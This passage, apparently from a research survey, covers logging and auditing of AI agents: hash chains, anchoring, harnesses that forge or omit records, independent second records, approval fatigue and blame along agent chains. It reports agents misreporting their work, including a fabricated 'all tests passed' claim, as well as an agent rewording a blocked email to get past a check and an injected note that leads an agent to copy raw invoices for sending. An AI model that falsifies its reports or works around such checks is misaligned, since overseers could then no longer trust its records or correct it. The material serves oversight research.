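A Merkle tree also lets an operator prove that a newer log extends an older one without sending the whole log. Suppose an auditor noted the root when the log had three entries and receives a new root when it has seven. The bank sends a pruned tree with just enough hashes to compute both roots. If they match the roots the auditor holds, the first three entries are unchanged. Without this check, a dishonest operator could fork the log by rolling it back to its second entry, adding different events from there and showing each auditor a different branch. Each branch would look consistent to someone who saw only that one.

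Crosby and Wallach assume that the organisation keeping the log is completely untrusted, which suits a dispute with a bank better than assuming that the threat is an intruder. But their approach works only if somebody checks the log. Whoever submits an event must immediately pass the signed root on to auditors, the auditors must compare the roots they receive, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. An operator who knows that nobody will examine a new entry can alter it freely. BankGPT's customers are unlikely to forward signed roots by hand, but a banking app could save the one that came with each answer and send it to a consumer body. The design also allows an operator to delete old events and prove that nothing else was deleted, which may help where privacy law requires erasure.

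A tree does not protect against a complete rewrite. Zhang concedes that someone with full control of the computer could stop the software, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. Such a log can protect the owner against the agent, but it will not convince anyone who distrusts the owner.

### Keeping the latest hash elsewhere

As with a chain, protecting a tree against rewriting requires someone else to hold the latest hash. Sending the hash to an outside party at regular intervals is called anchoring. The recipient might be a blockchain, a public register that accepts only additions, or a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time. The hash is only a few dozen bytes long, and sending it does not disclose the underlying conversation.

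Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, explains that an anchor shows only that a record existed in a particular form no later than a particular time. It does not show who made the record, whether the record is correct or exactly when the event happened. Compromised logging software can swap the real record for a harmless substitute before computing the hash, and the timestamp will then protect the substitute. When several agents submit hashes at once, network delays may also put the anchors in a different order from the actions themselves.

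In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what each layer of protection adds. Their recorder puts an agent's actions in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events, chains the roots of successive trees and publishes each result on a public blockchain. They generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it in four ways, each at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table shows how often a check detected the tampering as they added each layer.

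| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Plus Merkle trees | Plus anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed edits and deletions only at the final entry, because no later entry depends on its hash. Adding Merkle trees caught these changes, because the software had already sealed the last batch and the altered entry no longer matched. This assumes that the attacker leaves the sealed tree intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if an attacker takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, detection depends on copies held elsewhere. Only anchoring detected forks, because both branches of a fork are internally consistent. None of the checks raised a false alarm.

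These perfect scores mainly show that the software works as designed, because each percentage comes from ten positions in one artificial log and the results could be predicted from the mathematics. The time and storage measurements are more informative. With every layer in place, recording a typical event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log.

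Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the system logs one event per second, an intruder could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds or so without contradicting an anchor. Batches of ten would shorten that period to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder sits at a gateway for the agent's tool calls, so it misses any action that takes another route. Deleting an entire batch breaks the chain of roots, but an event that never reached the recorder leaves no break to find. They suggest running the gateway on protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to bypass the recorder, but they have not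 built it.

### False records with valid hashes

A hash chain also can't detect that a record was false when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues showed this with aider, a harness for programming tasks. They added a hash chain to its record and then made it misreport events as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, claiming that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 false records, as it should, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

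Few harnesses offer even this much protection. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks and found that thirteen kept no record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The other three kept an append-only log, and one of them also computed a checksum over the log.

A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and it had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from a second company gave the same verdict on fifteen frameworks and a slightly more favourable one on the sixteenth. It also found no framework with a record that an outsider could check. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit, but not these judgements. The audit required public source code, so it excluded closed products such as Claude Code.

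### What readers can tell from a record

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false record by reading it carefully. They used fourteen programming tasks, eight modelled on faults from real software in production and six taken from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs from open-source projects. They ran every task twice in each of five harnesses, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model and a seven-minute limit, which produced 140 records.

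Three models then read the records, along with two items that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code afterwards. Each model had to name the fault, quote the passages it relied on and judge whether anyone had altered the record. Human volunteers did some of the same tasks. In the table, a quotation counts as supported if it comes from anything other than the agent's own account.

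| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations actually supported | Quotations the reader called supported | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

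The records helped the models find faults. When given only the final code, no model identified the fault in more than 17% of cases. With the two outside items but no record, Claude identified it in 64% of cases and DeepSeek in 39%. The scores in the table may be somewhat high, because human graders who rechecked a sample of the answers were stricter than the models that had graded them.

The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. In one record, a tool's output listed a test file as unchanged, and the agent then claimed that all checks had passed. The output is some evidence about the file, but the agent's statement is only a claim. All three models often treated such claims as if something else supported them. Gemini called 96% of its quotations supported, but only 41% were.

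Even the true figures are inflated, because they count tool output that the harness had saved. Only 16% to 22% of quotations came from material that the harness had not written, partly because the experiment included only two such items. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations did not appear in the material. An auditor who uses a model to review thousands of logs should therefore not rely on the model's assessment of how well supported its findings are.

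To test whether tampering can be detected, Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records. They removed a passage, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a pass) or inserted something that never happened. They refined their method until Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The detection rates therefore apply to fairly careful forgeries, and readers would probably catch more of the clumsy ones. Gemini caught the most altered records, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones, so an auditor who relied on it would waste a lot of time.

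Missing material was especially hard to notice. The researchers gave Claude and DeepSeek the 28 false records from aider, plus some honest ones, and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude suspected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected the honest records more often than the incomplete ones.

Both did much better with the invented sentence, which Claude caught in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. The sentence described a test whose output was missing from the record, and a suspicious reader could notice that. Yet when the researchers had asked only what happened in the run, Claude had repeated the sentence as the agent's own report every time. Auditors should therefore ask directly whether a record is faithful, which takes no extra effort. Newer models may well catch more forgeries, but they too will have nothing to compare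 the record with when a reply is missing without a trace.

### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues made such a comparison possible by keeping an independent record of all the traffic between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then checked this record and the harness's own against each other. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the independent record, and had invented or rewritten anything that appeared only in its own.

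The fairest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses, because the researchers fixed every comparison rule before the runs began. After the runs, they altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations (all 19 insertions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 removals) and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. When the researchers later applied the same rules to the two remaining harnesses, the comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms.

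The comparison correctly identified missing material in 15 of the 84 clean records. The gaps were in unmodified SWE-agent's files, which lacked 37 of GPT-5.5's 412 tool calls, nearly all because the harness had rejected them. Among 365 unaltered records from all the runs, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

An investigator may need a log to include rejected calls because they show what an agent tried to do, even though they change nothing in the outside world. If a bank's agent asked to delete a customer database and the harness refused, the bank would want to know before giving that agent more access.

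An earlier test shows how much the comparison depends on well-chosen rules. On a different set of runs, the comparison detected 109 of 115 altered records. But with only the exceptions that the researchers had listed beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness had saved a final tool result but never sent it back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, only one false alarm remained. A bank that adopted a new harness should expect to spend time adjusting its rules in the same way.

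Two records can also agree and both be wrong. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failed test results to passes before the results reached either the model or the harness's record, so the log of the model's traffic contained the same false results. The log of programs included each program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. These codes revealed the false result in all 11 runs where one occurred, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

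In two of the runs with false results, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude recognised this when given only the harness's record, but changed its answer to "fixed" when also given the independent one. Seeing the same false result twice may have made it more convincing. An independent log of a conversation can prove that someone sent certain words, but checking whether those words are true requires a record of what happened.

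Dai and colleagues also had a model try to defeat the comparison. It found one weakness, which they repaired, and every attempt in a second round failed.

The tasks were all short programming jobs on five harnesses, so nobody knows how well the comparison would work for an agent that runs for days, or for a service like BankGPT with thousands of conversations at once. The comparison also does not cover the instructions that a harness writes into its own record. If a run ends before the last tool result goes back to the model, the independent record has only the exit code for that step, which is why the comparison missed one of the 17 rewrites in the main test.

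The most important assumption is that whoever runs the second recorder is honest. In a dispute over BankGPT, that might be the bank itself, which could rewrite both records to match. The model provider's copies help because the bank cannot change them, but they may not include every call. In the later runs with two more harnesses, Dai and colleagues could retrieve copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The provider's copies also cover only the exchange with the model, not what the tools did.

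### Whether a second record is worth the cost

Keeping an independent record takes few computing resources. It needs about 1.08 times the storage of the harness's record, although the paper's implementation used 2.78 times because it kept every intermediate copy of some files. Routing calls through the recorder added about a millisecond to each, which no customer would notice. The core software is about 230 lines long, plus 15 to 26 lines of rules for each harness's format.

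The running costs could be higher, because someone has to update the rules whenever a harness changes its format and investigate the resulting false alarms. The bank would also have to protect a second copy of its customers' financial conversations from thieves. If the bank runs the second recorder itself, it still needs an outsider to hold the latest hash. Otherwise, a court would have to take the bank's word for both records.

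For ordinary questions about mortgages, a hash chain with a daily anchor is probably enough. It guards against the most obvious risk, that somebody edits an answer after a complaint, for less than a cent a day at the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated. A full independent record makes more sense once an agent can move money, change customer files or approve applications. A hash chain would not reveal an omission or a false entry, and either could then hide an action that harmed someone.

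The bank may also have independent records already. The product catalogue team has its own log of searches, and the credit-scoring company has a log of the scores it returned. If BankGPT's harness recorded a rate of 4.1% and the catalogue's log shows 5.1%, staff can find the error without installing anything new, provided the two entries share an identifier and the catalogue team has not yet deleted its log.

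## Whether a record can settle a claim

Even if the catalogue team still has its log, the identifiers match and every hash verifies, the bank may be unable to tell whether BankGPT broke a rule, because an accurate record can lack the one fact the rule depends on. Nian and colleagues set out what a record must contain before an auditor can judge a single action. Zhao extends their approach to claims about many actions, such as a firm's assurance that a person approves every email its agent sends.

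### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write an auditor's verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). They argue that a verdict missing any of these parts is incomplete or untrustworthy, and propose measures for each.

| Part | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | Coverage: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity: the share of needed fields that survive, averaged over the recorded actions |
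| c, the context | In what circumstances? | The share of phases (such as retries and approvals) that the record shows, and the total size of the gaps |
| ν, the policy result | Did the action comply with a stated policy? | The share of policies that the record can decide, and the delay before a violation becomes visible |
| r, responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | The share of actions whose whole chain of responsibility is recoverable, and the average length recovered |
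| σ, integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A scale from 0 (no protection) through append-only and hash-chained to 3 (signed), and the time a check takes |

Suppose a later version of BankGPT can email customers and edit their files, and one day it takes 40 actions relevant to the bank's policies. The log has entries for 36 of them, so coverage is 36/40 = 0.9. To reconstruct an action, the auditor needs five fields: the tool, the time, the recipient, the attachment and the approver. Each entry has only the tool, the time and the attachment, so fidelity is 3/5 = 0.6. Fidelity is calculated only from the logged actions, so it excludes the four with no entry. Across all 40 actions, the auditor needed 200 fields, and the log holds 108 of them, or 54%.

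Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that its log records. If an agent took 40 actions and its log shows only 36, the auditor needs another source, such as the mail server's log, to learn the true total. A bank that takes the total from its own log will always calculate perfect coverage, because any action missing from the log is also missing from the total.

Coverage also gives every action equal weight. A score of 0.9 might be tolerable if the four missing actions were catalogue searches, but not if they were transfers of money. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when the main measures all reach thresholds that suit the deployment, but give no guidance on where to set them.

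Context can change the meaning of an action that the log records accurately. Suppose a policy check blocked an AI agent's first draft of an email, and the agent then reworded it and got a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the email that was sent cannot tell whether it was routine or a way around the check. If the log shows no approval, the auditor also cannot tell whether nobody approved the email or the software failed to record the approval.

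### How one missing field can defeat a policy

Suppose the bank's policy allows the agent to send a customer's documents only to the address on file. To check this, an auditor needs to know the recipient. If the log has no field for recipients, the auditor can't use it to check whether the agent followed the policy, however many entries it contains.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a policy requires, and R the set of fields that the auditor can recover from all the entries that bear on it. If any field in F is missing from R, the policy is undecidable, meaning that the record is consistent with both compliance and violation. Every other policy that depends on the missing field is undecidable too. If the recipient field is missing and four of the bank's ten policies depend on it, the auditor can decide at most six from the record.

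The proposition follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable", and Nian and colleagues admit that it is not deep. Their definition also seems too strict for rules with several conditions. Suppose a policy requires both an approval and the correct address, and a complete approval log shows that nobody approved the email. The agent broke the policy whoever received the email, but under the definition the policy would be undecidable because the recipient wasn't recorded. The proposition still shows why an organisation should list its policies before it designs its log.

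The proposition covers only policies that software can check mechanically. Applying a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judgement about what the words reveal, and adding a field to the record will not remove that need.

Legal questions often depend on facts that ordinary logs omit, such as how two events are related. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes a firm where one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends messages to the trading desk. The firm permits and logs both actions, but whether confidential information reached the traders depends on whether the messages drew on the documents. Janssen argues that a record can answer such a question only if it includes that link and identifies which data and channels fall into the relevant legal categories. Janssen has designed an experiment in which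 expert panels would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but has not reported results.

### Evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues support their case with three studies, all using tools they built themselves. One tool scans source code for security problems without running it. It reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent. It rated 269 of the findings critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Nearly two-thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends them without checking it.

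These findings concern security, and a tool that doesn't check its inputs could still keep an excellent log. Nian and colleagues treat them as indirect evidence because, they reason, projects with basic security gaps are unlikely to meet the harder demands of auditing. The raw count may also be too high. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

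A study of a firewall called Aegis tests whether keeping good records would slow an agent down. Aegis examines each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed record of the call's full arguments and the decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

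Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep records. But the study does not show that Aegis's records are good enough for an audit, because nobody tried to reach a verdict from them. Aegis is also less reliable at recording who originally requested a call than at recording which component made it.

The last study examines what an auditor can recover without logs. As each agent writes, software slightly biases the agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

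In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, it attributed only 22% to 24% at the agent level, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. These scores are hard to interpret. Guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, but the near-zero scores of the other methods suggest a stricter measure. The method works only if someone installed it beforehand. It can help show who wrote a passage, but not which files an agent deleted or whether it had permission.

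The studies cover separate pieces of the framework, and Nian and colleagues have not carried out a complete audit of one working system.

### Making a claim checkable

When accountants check a statement under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, they first ask whether there are suitable criteria to judge it by and whether they can obtain the evidence. Zhao applies the same test to claims about agents. A claim is auditable if four things are fixed before anyone reads the records:

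- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "our agent is safe" meets none of the criteria for a claim that a record can settle. Neither does "a person approves every external email", which comes from Zhao's main example, a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao replaces it with the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must fall within a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent.

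Three records are relevant to this claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, logs deliveries. The verdict is *contradicted* if the records establish that the agent sent at least one email that breached P-7. It is *supported* if they show that every relevant email was recorded and complied with P-7. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record.

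The new claim is much narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without affecting the verdict. It also lets a person approve documents for one recipient in a batch. A firm that passes such an audit should publish the narrow claim, because customers who read only the original would think the auditor had checked more than it did.

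Zhao then follows the claim through five states of evidence, using invented records.

| State | What the auditor has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets it email any domain | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration does not show what the agent sent |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a user approved the grant beforehand | This email complied |
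| C | For another email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, and the gateway shows delivery, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | This email broke P-7, which contradicts the March claim |
| D | An email has no grant reference or shared identifier, and the firm lost that hour of the grant log when it moved its storage | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows a fourth from the same account, with no grant | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the shared account |

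The auditor finds no grant in State C or State D but reaches a different result in each. In State C, the authorisation server's log is complete, so a grant missing from it was never made. In State D, someone may have approved the email during the hour for which the firm lost the log. Zhao would report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from any finding about the email.

In State E, the agent's log passes every signature and hash-chain check but contains no sign of a fourth email, so the auditor also needs the gateway's log.

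### Two worlds with the same log

Zhao proves that an auditor who has only the agent's log can never properly support the March claim. The argument runs as follows:

1. The auditor judges from the records alone, so identical records must produce the same verdict.
2. The auditor wants a sound rule, one that never calls a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.
3. The agent and the team that runs it write the agent's log, and they may leave an action out.
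4. In one possible world, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The claim is true.
5. In another possible world, the agent also sent email *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim is false.
6. The log lists *a* and *b* in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not.

The only sound verdict is therefore "undecidable." Signing the log or depositing its latest hash with an outsider doesn't change this, because *c* was never recorded in the log.

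The auditor can tell the two worlds apart using the gateway's log, because *c* appears in it only if the agent sent it. If the authorisation server's log is complete and has no grant for *c*, the auditor can declare the claim contradicted.

One authenticated email sent without approval refutes the claim that an agent had approval for every email it sent, even if the firm has lost the records of a hundred others. Supporting the claim requires evidence that every email was approved and that none went unrecorded. A thousand matching approvals are not enough if the agent could have sent another email by a route that nobody logs. An agent's critics therefore have an easier task than its operator, as long as somebody kept the record of the exception.

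An operator who wants to make such a claim could have the gateway refuse any email without a matching grant, as Zhao recommends. The auditor would then need to test the gateway and look for ways around it, instead of matching a month of emails to grants one by one.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof depends on a simplified model in which the audited party may omit actions but never records one it did not take. Real software can also record actions it did not take. Dai and colleagues made a harness add a fabricated sentence to its own record, and an ordinary bug could log an email that was never sent.

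The negative results still hold without this assumption. If the agent's log may also contain invented entries, more possible worlds fit any given set of records, so an auditor who could not support a claim before still cannot. However, claims become harder to contradict. In State C, the gateway shows that an email left the agent's account, but people can use that account too, so only the agent's own log entry ties the email to the agent. A firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but faulty software might create a false entry, and the auditor would then want the gateway to record which program sent the email.

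The model also assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server. This separation may satisfy the firm's risk committee. But for a regulator investigating the firm, all three logs come from the audited party, so by Zhao's own argument they could not support the claim.

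Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each outside service an agent calls sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge a receipt. But Figuera assumes that at least one of the services is honest, and services could collude with the company. An action that involves no outside service produces no receipt, and most services currently have no reason to issue any.

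State C also requires a complete grant log, which raises the same problem. Unbroken serial numbers would help, but the server that assigns them also writes the log. At some point the auditor has to trust somebody, and should name them in the verdict.

Zhao's standard of proof is also stricter than that of financial auditors. They test samples, accept a small risk of error and disregard trivial mistakes, while Zhao excludes all three practices. A firm could instead claim that at least 99% of its emails had approval. One exception would not refute this, and a random sample from a complete gateway log could support it quite well. For most commercial purposes, this claim would be more useful than one about every email. Even when a claim is "undecidable" from the records, an investigator may have good evidence that one explanation is far more likely.

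Zhao has not tested the method. A proper test would plant known violations, delete selected fields and records, and measure how often auditors reached the correct verdict and how long they took. Until someone runs one, the method is best used as a checklist for deciding which records to keep.

### What a logged approval proves

In State C, the agent's log records that a user clicked to confirm the email. The agent's own software wrote that entry and could have written it even if nobody had clicked, so the entry cannot support a claim that a person approved the email. Even a genuine click becomes a permission under P-7 only if the authorisation server also issued a grant for that recipient and attachment.

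The person who clicked may also have had no power to approve. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking authority in transactions, states that "approval cannot cure a lack of authority." A junior clerk at the bank could knowingly approve a loan above the clerk's limit, and the log would correctly show that the clerk approved it, even though the bank never authorised that approval. The proposal requires the approver to have independent authority for the transaction and to approve a hash of its exact terms, so the approval does not carry over if the amount changes.

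A person with the authority to approve an action may still not understand what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent has to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note hidden in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved and the file's name looks harmless, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

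Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about requests like this one and simpler ones. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, and the table compares three of them.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional prompt | 55.0% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
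| The instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Under the conventional prompt, reviewers approved more than half of the forbidden requests, so an audit trail would have recorded a genuine human approval for each of them. Showing reviewers the earlier steps greatly reduced these approvals. Organising the steps around the consequence may have reduced them further, but the estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points could be due to chance, since the interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Time spent is only a rough sign of understanding, since reviewers with the plain log took longest but did not have the best understanding.

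In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found similar behaviour in everyday tasks. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40.3%). Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but mostly chose to have the agent ask each time. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Participants still reported a strong sense of control.

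Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people who approved every action individually, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many travellers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 also let it read recent bank transactions. The log would show the same kind of approval in both cases, and a reviewer could not tell from it whether the person had chosen to extend the task or had not noticed that it had grown.

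People also approve requests because they are tired of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

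An organisation could make approvals stronger evidence by recording exactly what the reviewer saw, including the earlier steps, and tying each approval to the action's arguments. An auditor could then judge whether a reasonable person would have spotted the problem. The auditor would still need to interview the reviewer to find out what they understood.

### Responsibility along a chain of agents

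Suppose BankGPT asks a vendor's agent to check a customer's finances. The agent chooses a third-party add-on, which queries a data broker and returns another person's debts. The vendor's log records the query but not that BankGPT began the task. One measure used by Nian and colleagues credits only fully recovered chains, so it counts this action as a complete failure of attribution. Another measure, the average length of the recovered chain, gives some credit for the links that were recovered.

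Records are especially likely to have gaps where a chain of actions crosses between companies, since each company may hold only its part. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a coordinating agent is nominally in charge but may have little information about how its sub-agents reach their results, while a sub-agent controls the action but lacks the wider context. Blame may then fall on a human operator who could not have prevented the failure. A logged approval makes this more likely because it puts one person's name beside the harmful action.

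In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry that each agent in a long chain will carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding passes down unchallenged. They propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take on liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask for new authority. Since an agent cannot pay damages, a company would have to accept liability on its behalf, and the log would need to show which company did so and for what.

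Even a complete chain does not establish how much responsibility each party bears. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The software then grades each party's causal involvement in a harmful outcome. If two agents each send a command that would have been enough to cause an accident, preventing the accident requires cancelling both commands, so each agent receives a grade of 1/2. The software can also grade omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to order a required halt.

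Du and Chen separate involvement from culpability, which also requires the breach of a duty registered in advance. When they kept the facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the culpability finding reversed in 69.8% of cases. A log therefore cannot show who was to blame until someone has decided what each party was supposed to do.

On 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault, Du and Chen's system blamed nobody, while language models acting as judges always named a culprit, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. The simulations came from Du and Chen's own benchmark, and the system's guarantees assume that agents influence each other only through recorded messages and that nobody steals a signing key. The system would not detect a phone call between two operators. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that some outcomes emerge from the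 behaviour of the whole group and have no single point of failure.

### Who should bear the uncertainty

An auditor can conclude that a claim is undecidable, but a court still has to rule on it. Rules on the burden of proof determine who loses when a fact remains unproven. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that each party usually has to prove its own claims, with exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. If BankGPT's customer had to prove what the assistant said, the bank would benefit from its own failure to keep a log.

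The doctrine of spoliation limits this advantage. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a legal paper on AI training, describes how a party that fails to preserve evidence only it could access may face an adverse inference or have to bear the burden of proof. Du and Chen build a similar principle into their software, which reports each party's involvement as a range. Deleting a message after the log has been sealed can lower the bottom of a guilty party's range but not the top, and the report names the author of the missing message. Deletion can therefore create visible doubt about the party's involvement, but it cannot clear the party. This does not protect against actions that nobody recorded.

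How to treat an inconclusive record also depends on the decision at stake. Before an agent acts, doubt is a good reason to stop it. The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' interface distinguishes "violation" from "unknown", but its strict setting blocks actions with either label. For one agent, blocking cut the share of forbidden actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. A person can release a blocked email a few minutes later, but a finding that an employee or a firm broke a rule does lasting damage, so an auditor should not infer a violation from missing records alone.

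Regulated firms often have to demonstrate their oversight. *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, a 2026 paper on agents in small and medium-sized firms, describes test runs in which an agent assembled and discarded 219 contacts that it was not eligible to approach. Nobody kept the transcript, so the firm could have shown a regulator only a folder of sent emails. Adding a log did not change the agent's behaviour, but it gave the firm evidence of what the agent had done and when it had refused a request.

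The most defensible rule is probably that whoever had both the duty and the power to keep a record should be held responsible when it is missing. In State D, this would be the firm that lost an hour of its grant log, not the employee who may have approved the email or its recipient. In a dispute, the firm would have to show by other means that somebody approved the email. The rule is harder to apply to a bank that rents its harness and never controlled the log, unless its contract gave it access to the vendor's records.

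## Reading a log: what happened, what caused it and why

A reviewer with a complete audit trail still has to explain the harm. The trail gives the order of events but not their causes, and finding those depends, as Ojewale and colleagues put it, on "contextual interpretation and organizational judgment." An invented run of BankGPT shows how much the reviewer still has to work out. The log in this example is complete, unaltered and accurate, which sets aside the problem that readers often fail to notice altered records.

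| Step | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer gives an income of €30,000 and asks which mortgage would suit |
| 2 | The assistant writes a plan: confirm the income, search the catalogue, run the affordability check |
| 3 | It opens the customer's file and adopts the household income there, €58,000, which dates from before a divorce |
| 4 | It searches the catalogue with that figure and gets three mortgages, an interest-only one first |
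| 5 | A second agent, which checks affordability, tests the interest-only mortgage against €58,000 and passes it |
| 6 | The assistant writes, before answering, that an interest-only mortgage keeps monthly payments low |
| 7 | It recommends that mortgage and tells the customer that it has confirmed their income |

An underwriter later finds the mortgage unsuitable. A reviewer can use the log to establish every event and its order, including the conflict between the two incomes.

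It is less clear which step was decisive. Step 3 introduced the wrong figure, but the checker at step 5 could have compared it with what the customer had said. The cause is also uncertain. The old income may have produced the recommendation, or the assistant may favour whatever the catalogue lists first, or the prompt template may push it towards low monthly payments. All three were present in the run, and we cannot tell from the log which of them mattered. Step 6 contains a reason, but the assistant might have made the same choice without it.

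### The agent's own account

People usually rely on an agent's closing message rather than reading the whole log, but the model generated that message too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such messages with what coding agents actually did. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions that had both a closing message and a log, the message referred on average to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

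The 9.4% figure mainly measures how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. An agent that truthfully reported updating twelve files would get credit for one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. The figure shows that someone who reads only the report learns little about how the work was done, but it does not show that agents conceal things.

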